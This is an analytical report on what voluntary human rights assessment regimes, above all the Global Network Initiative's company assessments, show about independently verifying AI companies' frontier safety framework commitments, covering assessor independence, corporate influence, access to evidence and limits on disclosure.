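# What voluntary human rights assessment regimes teach about verifying AI companies' safety commitments

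## What is a voluntary assessment regime, and what is a frontier safety framework?

In a voluntary assessment regime, companies promise to meet a standard that the law does not impose, and let an outsider check whether they have met it. Such regimes exist for clothing factories, forests, mines, palm oil, bank loans and internet services. Most date from the 1990s and 2000s, so there is a long record of what outside examiners find and what they miss.

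That record has become relevant to artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangers they will test for and what they will do about them. Reuters reported that six AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Companies and their critics in other industries have argued for some thirty years over whether an outside auditor can make such promises dependable.

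### Why the schemes arose

In the 1990s, as American clothing and footwear brands moved production abroad, newspapers began to report on conditions in their suppliers' factories. The Fair Labor Association's *Building a Fair Labor Future* (2024) recounts the cases that shocked the American public. In August 1995, a garment factory in El Monte, California, was found to be holding more than 70 people in slavery behind barbed wire. The next year, reporters found child labour in the supply chain of the television star Kathie Lee Gifford's clothing brand, and further abuses at the foreign suppliers of well-known sportswear makers. The El Monte factory was in the United States, so distance was only part of the problem. Consumers blamed the brands even when other companies owned the factories.

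The voluntary schemes for forestry and technology companies have similar origins. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro ended without an agreement to stop deforestation, and FSC's *Our History* says this failure led environmentalists, businesses and community leaders to set up their own certification scheme. In the 2000s, technology companies stored messages and search records for users in countries whose governments wanted to read or suppress them. MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative* traces the scheme of that name to the alleged complicity of large companies in restrictions on free expression in China and elsewhere. In the best-known case, the Chinese journalist Shi Tao went to prison after Yahoo gave the authorities his account details.

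In 2008 John Ruggie, then the United Nations' special representative for business and human rights, said the root of the problem lay in "governance gaps created by globalization". Companies had a reach that societies lacked the capacity to manage. *Industry-Specific Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives That Govern Corporate Human Rights Standards* (Baumann-Pauly, Nolan, van Heerden and colleagues, 2017) starts from this phrase, which recurs throughout the literature. Governments were still involved to some extent. President Clinton convened the group of brands, unions and human rights organisations that became the Fair Labor Association, but governments mostly did not legislate across borders.

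*The Equator Principles* (2016), a paper for a United Nations inquiry into sustainable finance, reports that banks signed up to the principles mainly for reputation and risk management. A company that joins for its reputation has a reason to pass the assessment, but may not have a reason to fix the problems the assessor finds.

### Four regimes

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began in Toronto in 1993. According to FSC's *Our history*, its founders included environmental organisations, timber companies, traders and forestry unions, and its members sit in social, environmental and economic chambers that decide by consensus. Forest managers who want the FSC label promise to follow its principles for responsible forestry. Outside firms, which FSC calls certification bodies, assess whether they do. FSC planned from the start to accredit these firms, as BuildingGreen's *Forestry Certification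 Oversight Body Established* reported in 1994. In its annual report for 2025, FSC (2026) counted 171 million hectares under 1,678 forest management certificates. The average certificate therefore covers about 100,000 hectares, which is too much to inspect in full, so assessors have to sample.

The Fair Labor Association (FLA) dates from 1999. Companies, universities and civil society organisations each hold six of the 19 seats on its board, and an independent member holds the other, according to a presentation by the Fair Labor Association (2023). By 2024 it had 132 universities, which require the makers of their branded clothing to join, and more than 50 participating companies, including Nike, Adidas and Patagonia. Members promise decent conditions for the workers in their supply chains, including no forced labour and, in manufacturing, no workers under 15. Outside auditors, which the FLA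 calls monitors, inspect factories, and the FLA reviews each company. The word "accreditation" has two uses here. The founding charter of the Apparel Industry Partnership, the group that Clinton convened, provided for accrediting monitors. The FLA also accredits a company's compliance programme once it judges that the company has effective systems for protecting workers.

Ten financial institutions launched the Equator Principles in 2003. Banks that adopt them promise to finance large projects, such as dams and pipelines, only where the borrower assesses and manages the harm to people and the environment. At least once every three years, each signatory undertakes what the Equator Principles website calls an Independent Review, based on a sample of its transactions, and includes a summary in its annual reporting. No central body assesses the banks. *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026),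 by BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks, counted 126 signatories in June 2026. There had been 138 before many banks, particularly American ones, left in 2024, as members of a voluntary regime are free to do.

Technology companies, human rights and press freedom groups, academics and investors launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008, after more than two years of negotiation. Each constituency has an equal voice (Global Network Initiative, *Our Approach*). Companies promise to respect their users' freedom of expression and privacy when governments demand data, the removal of content or restrictions on communications. Outside assessors accredited by GNI examine each company every two to three years. GNI had 125 members in total at the end of 2025 (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*). Two of the six companies that completed assessments that year, Google and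 Meta, also develop frontier AI (Anjum, 2026, *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*).

FSC, the FLA and GNI are multi-stakeholder initiatives, which are voluntary schemes that companies govern jointly with outside groups such as NGOs, investors or academics. The Equator Principles are not a multi-stakeholder initiative, since the signatory institutions elect the steering committee and it answers only to them, as the Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* explains.

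### The six links

These regimes differ, but they all succeed or fail through the same chain of steps. *The New Regulators?* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, is the fullest survey of how common each step is. It covers 45 international multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies or governments.

1. The standard is the written promise against which someone measures the company. It may be exact (no workers under 15) or loose. GNI's test is whether a company is making good-faith efforts to implement its principles, with improvement over time.
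2. The assessor is the outside person or firm that does the examining. Of the 45 schemes, 41 evaluate their members, and 38 of those require a third party to do it.
3. Access to evidence covers the documents, sites and people that the assessor gets to see. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center did not record this for each scheme, though they regard on-site visits and protection for interviewees against reprisals as critical.
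4. The determination is the formal judgement on whether the member has met its commitments. It need not come from the assessor. Under the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), the assessor supplies information and GNI's board decides.
5. Publication lets people outside the scheme see the result. Only 15 of the 41 schemes that evaluate members require public documentation of the evaluation.
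6. The consequence is what follows for a company that falls short. In 35 of the 45 schemes the organisers have some power to impose sanctions. GNI's board can set corrective steps, place a company under special review or end its membership, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*.

These figures probably make the schemes look stronger than they are. They are based on the schemes' own websites in 2016 and cover only whether a feature existed, not whether anyone used it. A board that has never used its power of expulsion counts the same as one that uses it every year.

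The links also depend on one another. Nearly two thirds of the schemes with a power to sanction do not publish their evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use that power when they should. The Equator Principles' central office publishes banks' reports but determines little about them. It confirms that each report meets the minimum requirements, without guaranteeing that the report is accurate or complete, according to the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*.

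### Accountability and capture

In this report, a company is accountable when people outside it can establish whether it kept its promise and, if it did not, can make it put things right or face consequences. The evidence is adverse findings against particular companies, followed by results such as a corrective action plan (a dated list of steps the company must take) that the company carried out, a lost certificate, or back pay for workers. A regime can produce long reports for years without producing any of this evidence.

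A regime is captured when the companies it assesses control the standard, the assessor or the judgement enough to serve their own interests. Capture is hard to recognise because captured and healthy regimes can look alike on paper. If every member passes every assessment, the members may be excellent or the assessors may be too lenient. Finding out requires a second source of information, such as a court case, a journalist's investigation or a survey of workers, that shows what the assessor should have found. Other signs of capture are a standard that weakens after companies object to it, and assessors who lose clients when they are strict.

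Board seats are easy to count, but they are a rather weak sign of a group's power. In 17 of the 43 schemes with usable data, one group had at least twice as many representatives as any other. Civil society had the most seats in 18 schemes and industry in 16, but industry dominated the most lopsided boards. In three schemes, including PEFC, a rival to FSC in forest certification, industry had at least four representatives for every one from any other group. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center warn that equal numbers do not guarantee equal power, since NGOs may lack the money to prepare for meetings or the technical knowledge to contest what a company tells them. Daniele Gosteli of Amnesty International told Baumann-Pauly and colleagues that the most powerful participants, typically corporations, often dominate decisions, and that the result is a compromise Amnesty could not support.

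Only six of 44 schemes gave the people they exist to protect, such as workers and local communities, a place in their main decision-making body.

### Process and outcome

An assessor can check what a company has set up or what actually happened. If a clothing brand forbids excessive overtime, a process review would look at whether it has a written policy, a senior person responsible for it and training for suppliers. An outcome check would measure how many hours people in the factory worked last month. The brand can do well in the process review even if those people are still working excessive overtime.

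A case review falls between the two. It follows particular decisions or incidents through the company's system. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) combines a process review with case studies, typically eight per company. The case studies show how the system worked only in the cases reviewed. GNI acknowledges in its FAQ that, given billions of users and thousands of government requests a year, its board cannot determine whether a company acted properly in every instance.

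Assessors have decent reasons to check processes rather than outcomes. It costs less, it suits companies too large to inspect in full, and a sound process should prevent harms that nobody has thought to look for. Outcomes can also mislead, particularly when the harm is rare. A company that has never had a disaster may have been careful or lucky, and for the worst risks of AI, nobody wants to wait for a disaster to find out which.

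### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes the purpose as keeping the risks of developing and releasing such models at an acceptable level. The frameworks typically deal with catastrophic risks from chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

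In a hypothetical framework, a company sets a threshold that a model crosses if it can substantially help a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology make a dangerous virus. The company tests for that ability before each release. If the new model has it, the company must delay its release until it has added filters that block such requests and tightened security against theft of the model. Real frameworks vary in where they set the thresholds and how firmly they bind the company.

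Suppose the company then releases the model and announces that it followed its framework. To check this, an outsider would need to know whether the company ran the tests, whether it tried seriously to draw out the dangerous ability, what the results were, who decided that they fell below the threshold, and whether the safeguards were working on the day of release. Almost all of this information is in internal reports, staff conversations and computer systems. The public mostly sees the framework and the company's own account of having followed it. Homewood and colleagues point out that many people inside the company, including senior managers and the board, also lack this information and rely on what the staff applying the framework tell them.

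Part of the secrecy has a good reason. Telling an outside reviewer how a company protects its models creates another way for that information to leak, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They still favour a "compliance review", in which an independent party with inside access examines whether the company follows its own framework. This review doesn't test the model or assess whether the framework is any good, which is the purpose of a separate "adequacy review". A company could pass every compliance review even if it set its thresholds so high that no model ever reached them.

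Human rights schemes are a useful comparison because they also rest on a voluntary promise about conduct that outsiders cannot see, and they have been running long enough for some of their failures to become known. The comparison is imperfect, though. An assessor of factories or data requests can sample from thousands of ordinary events and apply a shared standard. Each AI company writes its own framework for a technology that changes within months, and the disasters the framework is meant to prevent have not happened.

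## How does the Global Network Initiative assess a technology company?

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) publishes its procedure in the Assessment Toolkit, a manual for assessors whose current edition dates from May 2024. A new member first assesses itself. Later, an outside assessor examines the company and writes a report, and GNI's Board votes on the company's record. The company takes part in nearly every step, including choosing the assessor and editing the report.

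In a hypothetical case, a messaging company belongs to GNI. In March 2024 the interior ministry of a country where it operates demands, without a court order, the names, phone numbers and messages of everyone in a group chat about a strike. The company's written policy is to insist on a court order, but an employee in the local office gives in and hands over the names and phone numbers of the three organisers. The company withholds the messages and the other names.

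The company has discretion at nine stages between this event and the public result.

| Stage | What the company can decide | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the assessor | Which accredited assessor to use, and the fee, timeline, geographical scope and confidentiality terms | GNI approves the pool, and its Board rules on any new doubt about independence |
| Process review | Who writes the first draft of the answers | The assessor checks the answers and must write two parts alone |
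| Case selection | Which cases to propose, and whether to agree to other people's | The assessor must agree too, and must explain each rejected nomination |
| Access to evidence | What to withhold as secret, privileged or commercially sensitive | The assessor must report any withholding that hampered the work |
| Editing the report | What to correct, and which non-public information to keep out | The assessor stays responsible for the content |
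| Review meeting | What extra context to give | Reviewers can question both company and assessor |
| Recommendations | Whether to accept, modify or reject them | The company must explain itself, and reviewers weigh its response next time |
| Corrective action plan | Which steps to take, and by when | The company must include measurements and report its progress |
| Publication | Which non-public information to exclude, and the form of its own statement | GNI publishes the Board's finding |

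### The good-faith standard

Under the Global Network Initiative's *Accountability, Policy & Learning Framework*, the Board judges whether the company's whole record for the period, both its internal systems and its conduct in particular cases, shows a good-faith effort that improves over time. It allows for the company's size, business model and markets. The Board does not rule on whether the company handled the ministry's demand correctly.

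The principles leave some hard choices to the company. According to the Global Network Initiative's FAQ, a company should obey the law wherever it operates. Where that law falls below international human rights standards, the company should avoid or reduce the harm as far as it can, and be able to show that it tried. GNI's Implementation Guidelines give specific steps for doing this, such as reading each government demand narrowly and asking for it in writing.

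GNI does not publish a score that a company must reach or a list of failures that would rule out a favourable finding. Reviewers must treat the company's response to earlier recommendations as an important factor, though the company may reject a recommendation if it explains why.

Judging companies on effort makes sense when they work under laws they cannot change, and it would be harsh to fail a company that handles thousands of demands a year because one employee gave in to one. But this test also makes failure hard to prove, because a reviewer who thinks the company should never have exposed the three organisers still has to show that the company as a whole was not making a real effort.

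### Self-assessment and the reporting period

After one year of membership, a company assesses itself by answering the toolkit's questions and presents the result to the Board. Board members can then name issues they want the first independent assessment to cover, but the Board makes no finding at this point.

Each independent assessment covers a fixed reporting period. For one group of returning companies in the current cycle, that period ran from 1 April 2022 to 31 December 2024. If the messaging company is in that group, the strike demand falls inside the period. A gap separates one cycle's reporting period from the next, and assessors can take cases from that gap only by exception.

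### Hiring the assessor

An organisation seeking GNI accreditation as an assessor submits the CVs of the people who would lead the work, attests that it meets GNI's criteria for independence and competence, and signs a master contract with GNI. Its staff then attend training before each assessment cycle. *GNI Requests Proposals for Assessor Accreditation* (2024) also announced a fee for accreditation. GNI's documents differ on who decides whether to accredit an applicant. The toolkit names the Accountability Committee, which is open to members from all four of GNI's groups, while the FAQ names the Board.

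The Global Network Initiative's *Accredited Assessors* lists 13 organisations, mostly law firms and consultancies, along with the accounting firm Deloitte. Several also work for technology companies. The law firm Foley Hoag advises leading platforms and cloud providers on human rights and legal compliance. Steptoe, another law firm, advises companies on interpreting and applying GNI's own principles. GNI would probably struggle to find assessors who understood government data demands and had never worked for the companies that receive them.

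A company may choose any assessor in the pool. The two then sign their own contract, which sets the cost, payment terms, timeline and geographical scope, and may add confidentiality duties beyond those that GNI imposes. If the contract leaves out the country involved in the strike demand, the assessor may never look there. As a safeguard, the assessor must describe in the report which regions bear on users' rights and therefore belong in the assessment. Reviewers who know the company's business could then question an odd omission.

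GNI has several rules to protect the assessor's independence. Assessors must follow a policy on gifts, charge no more than customary fees and disclose prior ties. For 12 months after an assessment, they may not take a job with the company or do GNI-related advisory or assessment work for it. If another member or GNI's staff raise a new concern about the chosen assessor, the Board settles it by simple majority. Assessments are at least two years apart, so the 12-month bar expires before the next one and the same firm can compete for the contract again, which gives a firm that hopes to be rehired some reason to keep the company happy.

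### The process review

For the process review, the assessor works through a questionnaire on governance, risk assessment, the handling of government demands, and openness towards users. Most answers are short. The toolkit suggests 50 words on how the company's board oversees its human rights work and 500 on its policies for government demands, though answers may be longer where a question needs it.

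The questions about government demands include whether the company requires governments to follow their own legal procedures, what it does when an official gives no written order, whether it interprets demands narrowly, and whether it keeps detailed records of them. The assessor also records, yes or no, whether the company has procedures for challenging a suspect demand in court where appropriate.

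The company decides whether its own staff or the assessor will write the first draft of the answers. If the company writes them, the assessor verifies them by asking further questions and requesting evidence. Only the assessor writes the opening part, on scope and access, and the closing part, on strengths, concerns and recommendations.

The messaging company would do well in this review. Its staff can truthfully write that company policy requires a court order, and the assessor can confirm this by reading the policy. An interview with the local office might reveal that staff there ignore the policy, but the procedure doesn't guarantee one.

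Timing can also help the company, because the review describes policies as they stood at the end of the reporting period. A company that had no rule about court orders in March 2024 could adopt one that December, and the assessor would describe the new rule. The report would cover the earlier policy only where it was relevant, for instance because staff had followed it in one of the case studies.

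### How a case gets onto the list

GNI suggests that four of the usual eight case studies should cover specific government demands, two about freedom of expression and two about privacy. It strongly suggests that at least two more should cover how the company assesses risks before it acts, for example before entering a new country. The mix can vary with the company's business. Makers of network equipment rarely receive demands for user data, so GNI encourages them to show how they vet their customers, especially governments.

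GNI's members from outside industry begin the selection of cases by writing general guidance on the kinds of case that assessments should cover. A working group of these members then writes a confidential annex for each company, in which it nominates particular incidents or policies and names the principle that each one involves. The group also holds a call with the company and its assessor. Meanwhile, the company proposes its own cases. The assessor compares the two lists, adds anything it knows about where the company faces its hardest problems, and suggests a selection. The company and the assessor then agree on the final list.

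The nominators cannot insist on a case, but if the company and the assessor leave one out, the assessor must record the omission in the report and explain why. Without this rule, a company could drop its most embarrassing incident and the reviewers might never know that anyone had asked about it. But the report is confidential, so a company that turns down a nomination has to justify itself only to GNI's members.

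Outsiders can nominate only cases they have heard about. If the police arrested the strike organisers and a local rights group published the ministry's letter, an NGO in the working group could nominate the case. If the arrests never happened, or nobody connected them with the company, only the company or an assessor who noticed the demand in its records could nominate it. The company would have little reason to do so, though GNI asks for cases that show a company's difficulties as well as its successes.

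GNI also discourages everyone involved from choosing cases that the company cannot describe in enough detail for a proper discussion. This is practical advice, but it makes cases that fall under secrecy laws less likely to be chosen. A government that forbids a company to mention a demand may also keep that demand out of the assessment.

The eight cases are not a random sample, and a "case" may be one incident, a set of similar incidents, or the company's general approach to operating in a country, so the cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate. They are better suited to showing how staff reason under pressure, provided the assessor speaks to the staff involved. GNI requires case studies to draw on original documents and interviews with people who dealt with the case directly.

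### Who writes and edits the report

The company may also write the case studies, except for the assessor's comments at the end of each one. For the strike demand, its lawyers might write that the company "narrowed an informal request and protected message content". This is accurate but omits that the company broke its own rule. An assessor who had interviewed the local employee could add that in the comments.

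The company then reviews the whole report twice. It can correct factual errors, suggest revisions and mark information for removal in the first draft. It then checks the assessor's final draft for accuracy and can remove further confidential material. A law firm working for GNI without charge also reads the report for antitrust problems, because competing companies will see it.

The assessor may include non-public information in the report only with the company's express permission. The company can therefore give the assessor access to all its files and still decide how much of their content reaches the reviewers. For example, it could ask the assessor not to name the country, or to leave out its lawyer's advice on whether the disclosure was legal.

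GNI accepts that a company may have to withhold some material from the assessor because of the law, attorney-client privilege, users' privacy, contracts or competition. The company must tell the assessor as precisely as it can what it is withholding. Every assessor must state whether they had enough access to do the work and comment on each instance in which withheld information materially affected the assessment.

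This statement protects against a company that hides records from the assessor. It offers less protection when the company shows the assessor its records but keeps their contents out of the report. The messaging company's assessor could truthfully declare that access was sufficient, even though the report the reviewers read named neither the ministry nor the country.

### The review meeting and the vote

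The finished report goes to a task force of the Accountability Committee, made up of companies, NGOs, academics and investors. Task force members have three weeks to read it in a secure online portal, where they may not download or print it. They can send questions before they meet the company and the assessor for at least an hour.

The company makes a brief opening statement. The assessor then presents the findings, including whether access was sufficient, and takes questions. Reviewers may ask about substance as well as method, but they may not try to draw out non-public information beyond what the report contains, and the assessor may not disclose it. If someone asks whether the interior ministry had a court order, and the company has kept this out of the report, the assessor can only say that confidentiality prevents a full answer, though a reviewer might draw a conclusion from that.

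The assessor leaves before the task force discusses its finding. If the members cannot reach consensus, they vote without the company under assessment. A finding needs two thirds of the full task force and at least half of each group. The toolkit's model form has six company voters, three NGO voters, two academics and one investor, so two thirds is eight votes. A favourable finding requires at least three companies, two NGOs, one academic and the investor, plus one more vote. Two NGOs or the investor alone can block it.

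This is a check on the companies, since they cannot clear a fellow member without support from every other group. The form offers two outcomes, that the company is making a good-faith effort or that it is not, and each needs eight votes. GNI's published rules leave open whether a seven-to-five split means that the company has failed or that the task force has not decided.

The Board takes the final decision. Under the Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, it has up to 13 members: six from companies, three from NGOs, two academics, one investor and an independent chair. It too needs the votes of two thirds of all seats and half of each group, or nine votes on a full Board, and an absent member's seat still counts in the total. If the Board accepts a favourable finding unchanged, the process ends. If it wants to depart from a favourable finding, it must first meet the company and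 the task force. After an unfavourable finding, the company, the assessor and the task force may all attend the Board's discussion.

The same majority applies when the Board punishes a company. With all six company seats filled, at least three company representatives must agree before the Board can place a member company under special review or expel it. The Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors* lists people from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nokia and Orange in the company seats, and all five companies were due for assessment in the current cycle. A company steps aside when its own case comes up, but it votes on companies that will later vote on it. Peers know the business well and may spot a weak excuse, but they also have a reason to go easy on one another.

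### When a company falls short

If the final report identifies a compliance problem or a pattern of them, the company must write a corrective action plan, with advice from GNI if needed. The plan sets out how the company will measure the results and when it will finish, and the company reports its progress to GNI's executive director. The messaging company might promise to retrain its local offices within six months and to send every demand without a court order to headquarters. Both steps would be sensible, but the company must take them only if the problem is still in the final report after two rounds of editing.

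The Board can go further and place a company under special review if the company does not comply with GNI's requirements or has failed to carry out corrective steps. The review lasts 120 days, during which the company must come into compliance. The Board can end the review early if the company complies sooner, or extend it for as long as the company needs to fix the problem. GNI sets no maximum length, so a special review could in principle continue until the next assessment.

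Expulsion is the last resort. The Board must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. An expelled company may apply again after two years if the Board is satisfied that it has fixed the problem. GNI's rules don't provide for fines or for compensation to users.

### What the public and the users learn

GNI publishes the Board's finding on each company in its annual report, along with a summary of progress, general lessons and examples of the types of demand that companies receive. The Board and the assessed companies agree on what to tell the public, and each company may exclude non-public information that it shared during the assessment. GNI combines the cases before publication and leaves most of them anonymous. GNI argues that without this secrecy, companies would not discuss sensitive demands with NGOs and investors at all.

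The company itself must also report the outcome within six months of the annual report, or as soon as possible afterwards if its internal policies prevent it from meeting that deadline. It chooses the format, but GNI asks it to avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass". This is fair, since the Board judged the company's effort and did not certify its conduct. However, readers who see only that a company made "a good faith effort" may well think it passed.

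The three strike organisers would probably learn nothing from any of this. They could complain to GNI, but under its charter, last revised in April 2024, GNI will forward complaints about a company to that company until GNI has developed a complaints procedure.

### What changed in the fifth cycle

The fifth cycle of assessments began on 1 July 2024 with the largest changes since the first in 2013/14. GNI had outgrown its old procedure. It was founded with 22 members and had over 100 by January 2025, according to *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025). The first cycle covered three companies (Google, Microsoft and Yahoo), and the fourth covered 11, all at about the same time. Before the fifth cycle, the Board alone reviewed every report. Aung, who manages the assessments for GNI, says the Board brought the Accountability Committee into the reviews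 to draw on the wider membership's expertise, and staggered the assessments to spread the work.

New laws were the other main reason. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires very large online platforms to assess the risks they create and to pay for independent audits. *Adapting the GNI Assessments for Mandatory Due Diligence Regulations* (Aung, 2024) sets out the two conditions on which GNI now accepts this work as evidence. A specific legal requirement must overlap directly with a specific part of GNI's questionnaire, and an independent third party must have checked the company's efforts during the same period and shared the relevant results with the GNI assessor. If a company takes a step only in Europe, the assessor needs further evidence about the rest of the world.

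This spares companies from proving the same thing twice. It should not weaken the examination of government demands much. Aung's examples of overlap with the European law cover governance, risk assessment, transparency and users' complaints, but not the questions on how a company responds to governments. Outsiders cannot check in detail how assessors apply the conditions, because GNI keeps the guidance on this out of the public toolkit, partly to protect companies' employees in repressive countries.

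GNI has also changed what assessors look for. It has written guidance for different kinds of service, since a cloud provider and a telephone network face different demands. Assessors also receive guidance on indirect pressure. *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* (Aung, 2024) includes among its examples vaguely worded laws against "harmful" content and mandatory age verification, which can restrict speech or privacy without any official ordering a company to remove a post or identify a user. The case studies may now also cover how companies assess the human rights risks of their AI features, including generative AI.

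Companies can also bring a current problem to the Accountability Committee before their assessment, in what GNI calls a tabletop exercise, and get advice while they can still use it. In the strike case, a company that consulted the committee on the day the ministry wrote might have withheld the organisers' names. A company can later count the exercise as one of its eight cases, and the assessor then checks whether its presentation was accurate and complete. The exercise is voluntary, and it works only for demands that the company's headquarters knows about.

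The staggered assessments have fallen behind schedule. The Global Network Initiative's *Revisions to GNI’s Fifth Cycle of Independent Company Assessments* (2023) scheduled the independent assessments to finish by the end of 2025, but several companies, including Microsoft and Nokia, were assessed only in 2026, according to Anjum. Anjum also reports that GNI released the first results in November 2026 and will publish results from the 2026 assessments in 2027. For a returning company whose reporting period began in April 2022, more than four and a half years could pass between a government's demand and the first public report on how the company was doing.

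## What have the Global Network Initiative's assessments found, and what have they missed?

Two cases in China show what the founders of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) wanted to prevent. In April 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to tell a website abroad how officials had ordered newspapers to treat the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the authorities details of the account, and a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison, of which he served more than eight. In January 2006 Google launched a Chinese search engine that left out results the government wanted hidden. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, took part in the negotiations that led to GNI. EFF (2013) recalled that trust between internet companies and human rights groups was "at an all-time low" in 2006.

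Both cases became public without an assessor. The court cited Yahoo's information in its verdict, and Google itself announced the censorship. GNI's harder task is to find demands or projects that nobody outside the company has heard of.

### Thirty favourable findings

Assessors first reviewed the policies and procedures of GNI's three founding companies, a phase that Global Network Initiative (2012) described as the first of its kind in the world. They then reviewed cases, and GNI's Board has since judged companies in four completed cycles.

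| Cycle | Results published | Companies assessed | Companies the Board found to be making good-faith efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | January 2014 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | All 3 |
| 2015/16 | July 2016 | Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Yahoo | All 5 |
| 2018/19 | April 2020 | Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia, Verizon Media (then the owner of Yahoo), Vodafone | All 11 |
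| 2021/22 | October 2023 | BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone, Yahoo | All 11 |

That makes 30 determinations on 14 companies, none of them negative. Anjum did not report a negative one in November 2026 either, when GNI released the results of the fifth cycle's first six assessments.

This perfect record has several possible explanations. Companies volunteer for GNI, so the worst offenders may never join. The standard requires effort and improvement, which a company with a few human rights staff can usually show. The Board may also be too lenient with GNI's own members. Members can also leave before a bad result, though there is no evidence that any has left for that reason. Vodafone received favourable findings in two cycles, and its *Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment* now refers to the company's "previous membership".

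The best-documented cycle is the fourth, which covered policies and cases from October 2019 to October 2021. Assessors read thousands of pages, examined 88 cases and held 114 interviews, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). That is about ten interviews per company. Assessors spoke to frontline teams as well as senior managers, but they reached very few of the employees at Google and Microsoft, which each had more than 170,000.

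The choice of cases is more reassuring. The Global Network Initiative's full report on the cycle, *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), states that 68 of the 88 cases responded to suggestions from members outside industry. The companies had to agree to these cases, but they did not choose only their own favourites. Fewer than half the cases concerned a specific government demand, and most of the others concerned a company's wider operations, such as how it assessed risks before acting.

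The six companies that completed assessments in 2025 were Google, Meta, Verizon, the African telecom company MTN, the video-call company Zoom and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The last three were new to the process, and the advice Anjum reports for them was fairly basic. Zoom was advised to create a dedicated human rights function under a senior leader, which all 11 companies in the fourth cycle already had. The Wikimedia Foundation was advised to write down standard procedures for responding to governments, and MTN to simplify its human rights playbook and adapt it for regional staff who are not experts. The advice to MTN may matter most, because a headquarters policy doesn't protect people if local staff can't use it.

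Anjum's account of the established members is mainly about how their internal structures have grown. For instance, Google has brought its council of senior executives on human rights into a larger compliance council, and Verizon requires specialist human rights lawyers to review high-risk demands.

### What companies changed

GNI's recommendations do not bind companies, but companies have acted on a number of them. By the fourth cycle, Google had formalised its human rights programme and appointed a global head of human rights. Following earlier advice, it had also started an annual symposium to keep employees better informed and developed training for the teams that handle content and government relations. Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn had begun to share what they learned from handling government requests. Vodafone had added controls to check whether its national companies followed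 its policy on law enforcement demands. Meta had expanded the range of situations in which it might examine human rights risks, and Yahoo had expanded its training.

Some of these changes would probably not have happened without an outsider asking about them two years later, but nearly all the changes concern staff, training and procedure. GNI does not report whether Vodafone's new controls led it to refuse a demand it would previously have accepted, or whether any user was safer because Google had a head of human rights.

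Global Network Initiative (2016) provides some evidence about outcomes. It reported that the 59 cases in the second cycle included demands that companies had fully or partly refused, and challenges in local courts, but it gave no numbers for the refusals.

Some of the assessors' advice also suggests weaknesses that a favourable finding does not show. In the fourth cycle, they suggested that Meta use spot checks or internal audits to review its responses to government demands. They praised Nokia's human rights culture but noted that staff who settled problems informally could leave gaps in the records. Outside assessors rely on such records, so they have more difficulty finding fault with a company that keeps poor ones.

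Hickok, who covered the first assessment cycle for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian member of GNI, reported that GNI was planning a mechanism for people who felt a member company had broken its commitments. GNI still had no such mechanism ten years later, when it revised its charter.

### What the public reports leave out

The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports* gives another reason for combining cases and keeping some anonymous, which is that resisting government demands would be harder if governments could read how companies do it. This is plausible, since a police force that knew which legal argument Google had used against it could prepare an answer.

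However, readers do not get the evidence they would need to judge the Board. The fourth-cycle report has several pages on each company, mostly about committees, policies and training. It includes the assessors' main praise and some of their recommendations. It does not list the demands each company received in its eight or so cases, what the company did about each one, or what the assessor thought of the decision. GNI added a supplement on the cases in February 2024, more than two years after the assessment period ended. *GNI Releases Case Studies from the Fourth Assessment Cycle* (2024) describes the supplement's contents as a sample of the full set.

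The reports also make it hard to judge how much access assessors had. In the fourth cycle, the six firms that assessed the 11 companies told the Board they had seen enough at each one to do their work. But according to the same report, American law can forbid companies to disclose secret surveillance orders. Where assessors lacked direct access to a document, they interviewed managers, sent the company written questions or read files on an employee's screen. These substitutes may have been adequate, but "sufficient access" means enough to complete the assessment as GNI designed it, and that design leaves out some of the most intrusive demands a government can make.

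The problem goes back to the first cycle, when the law firm Foley Hoag and the accounting firms KPMG and PwC did the assessments. Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of attorney-client privilege had limited what the assessors could see. The assessments also concentrated on the services that each company considered riskiest, as Global Network Initiative's *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014) explained. Microsoft's assessment did not cover the Chinese version of Skype, even though the scheme began with two scandals in China. *Global Networking Initiative assesses Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo on compliance* (2014), an otherwise very positive blog post, singled out this omission as a concern.

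### Two members resign

EFF resigned on 10 October 2013, four months after newspapers began publishing the documents Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. It credited GNI with helping to make companies more careful and more open, and it did not accuse the companies of bad faith. But the documents had convinced EFF that companies could be under secret orders they were not allowed to mention, even in GNI's confidential meetings. It no longer felt able to sign joint statements that relied on what companies told their fellow members about the security of their products. It also did not believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover what governments did in secret.

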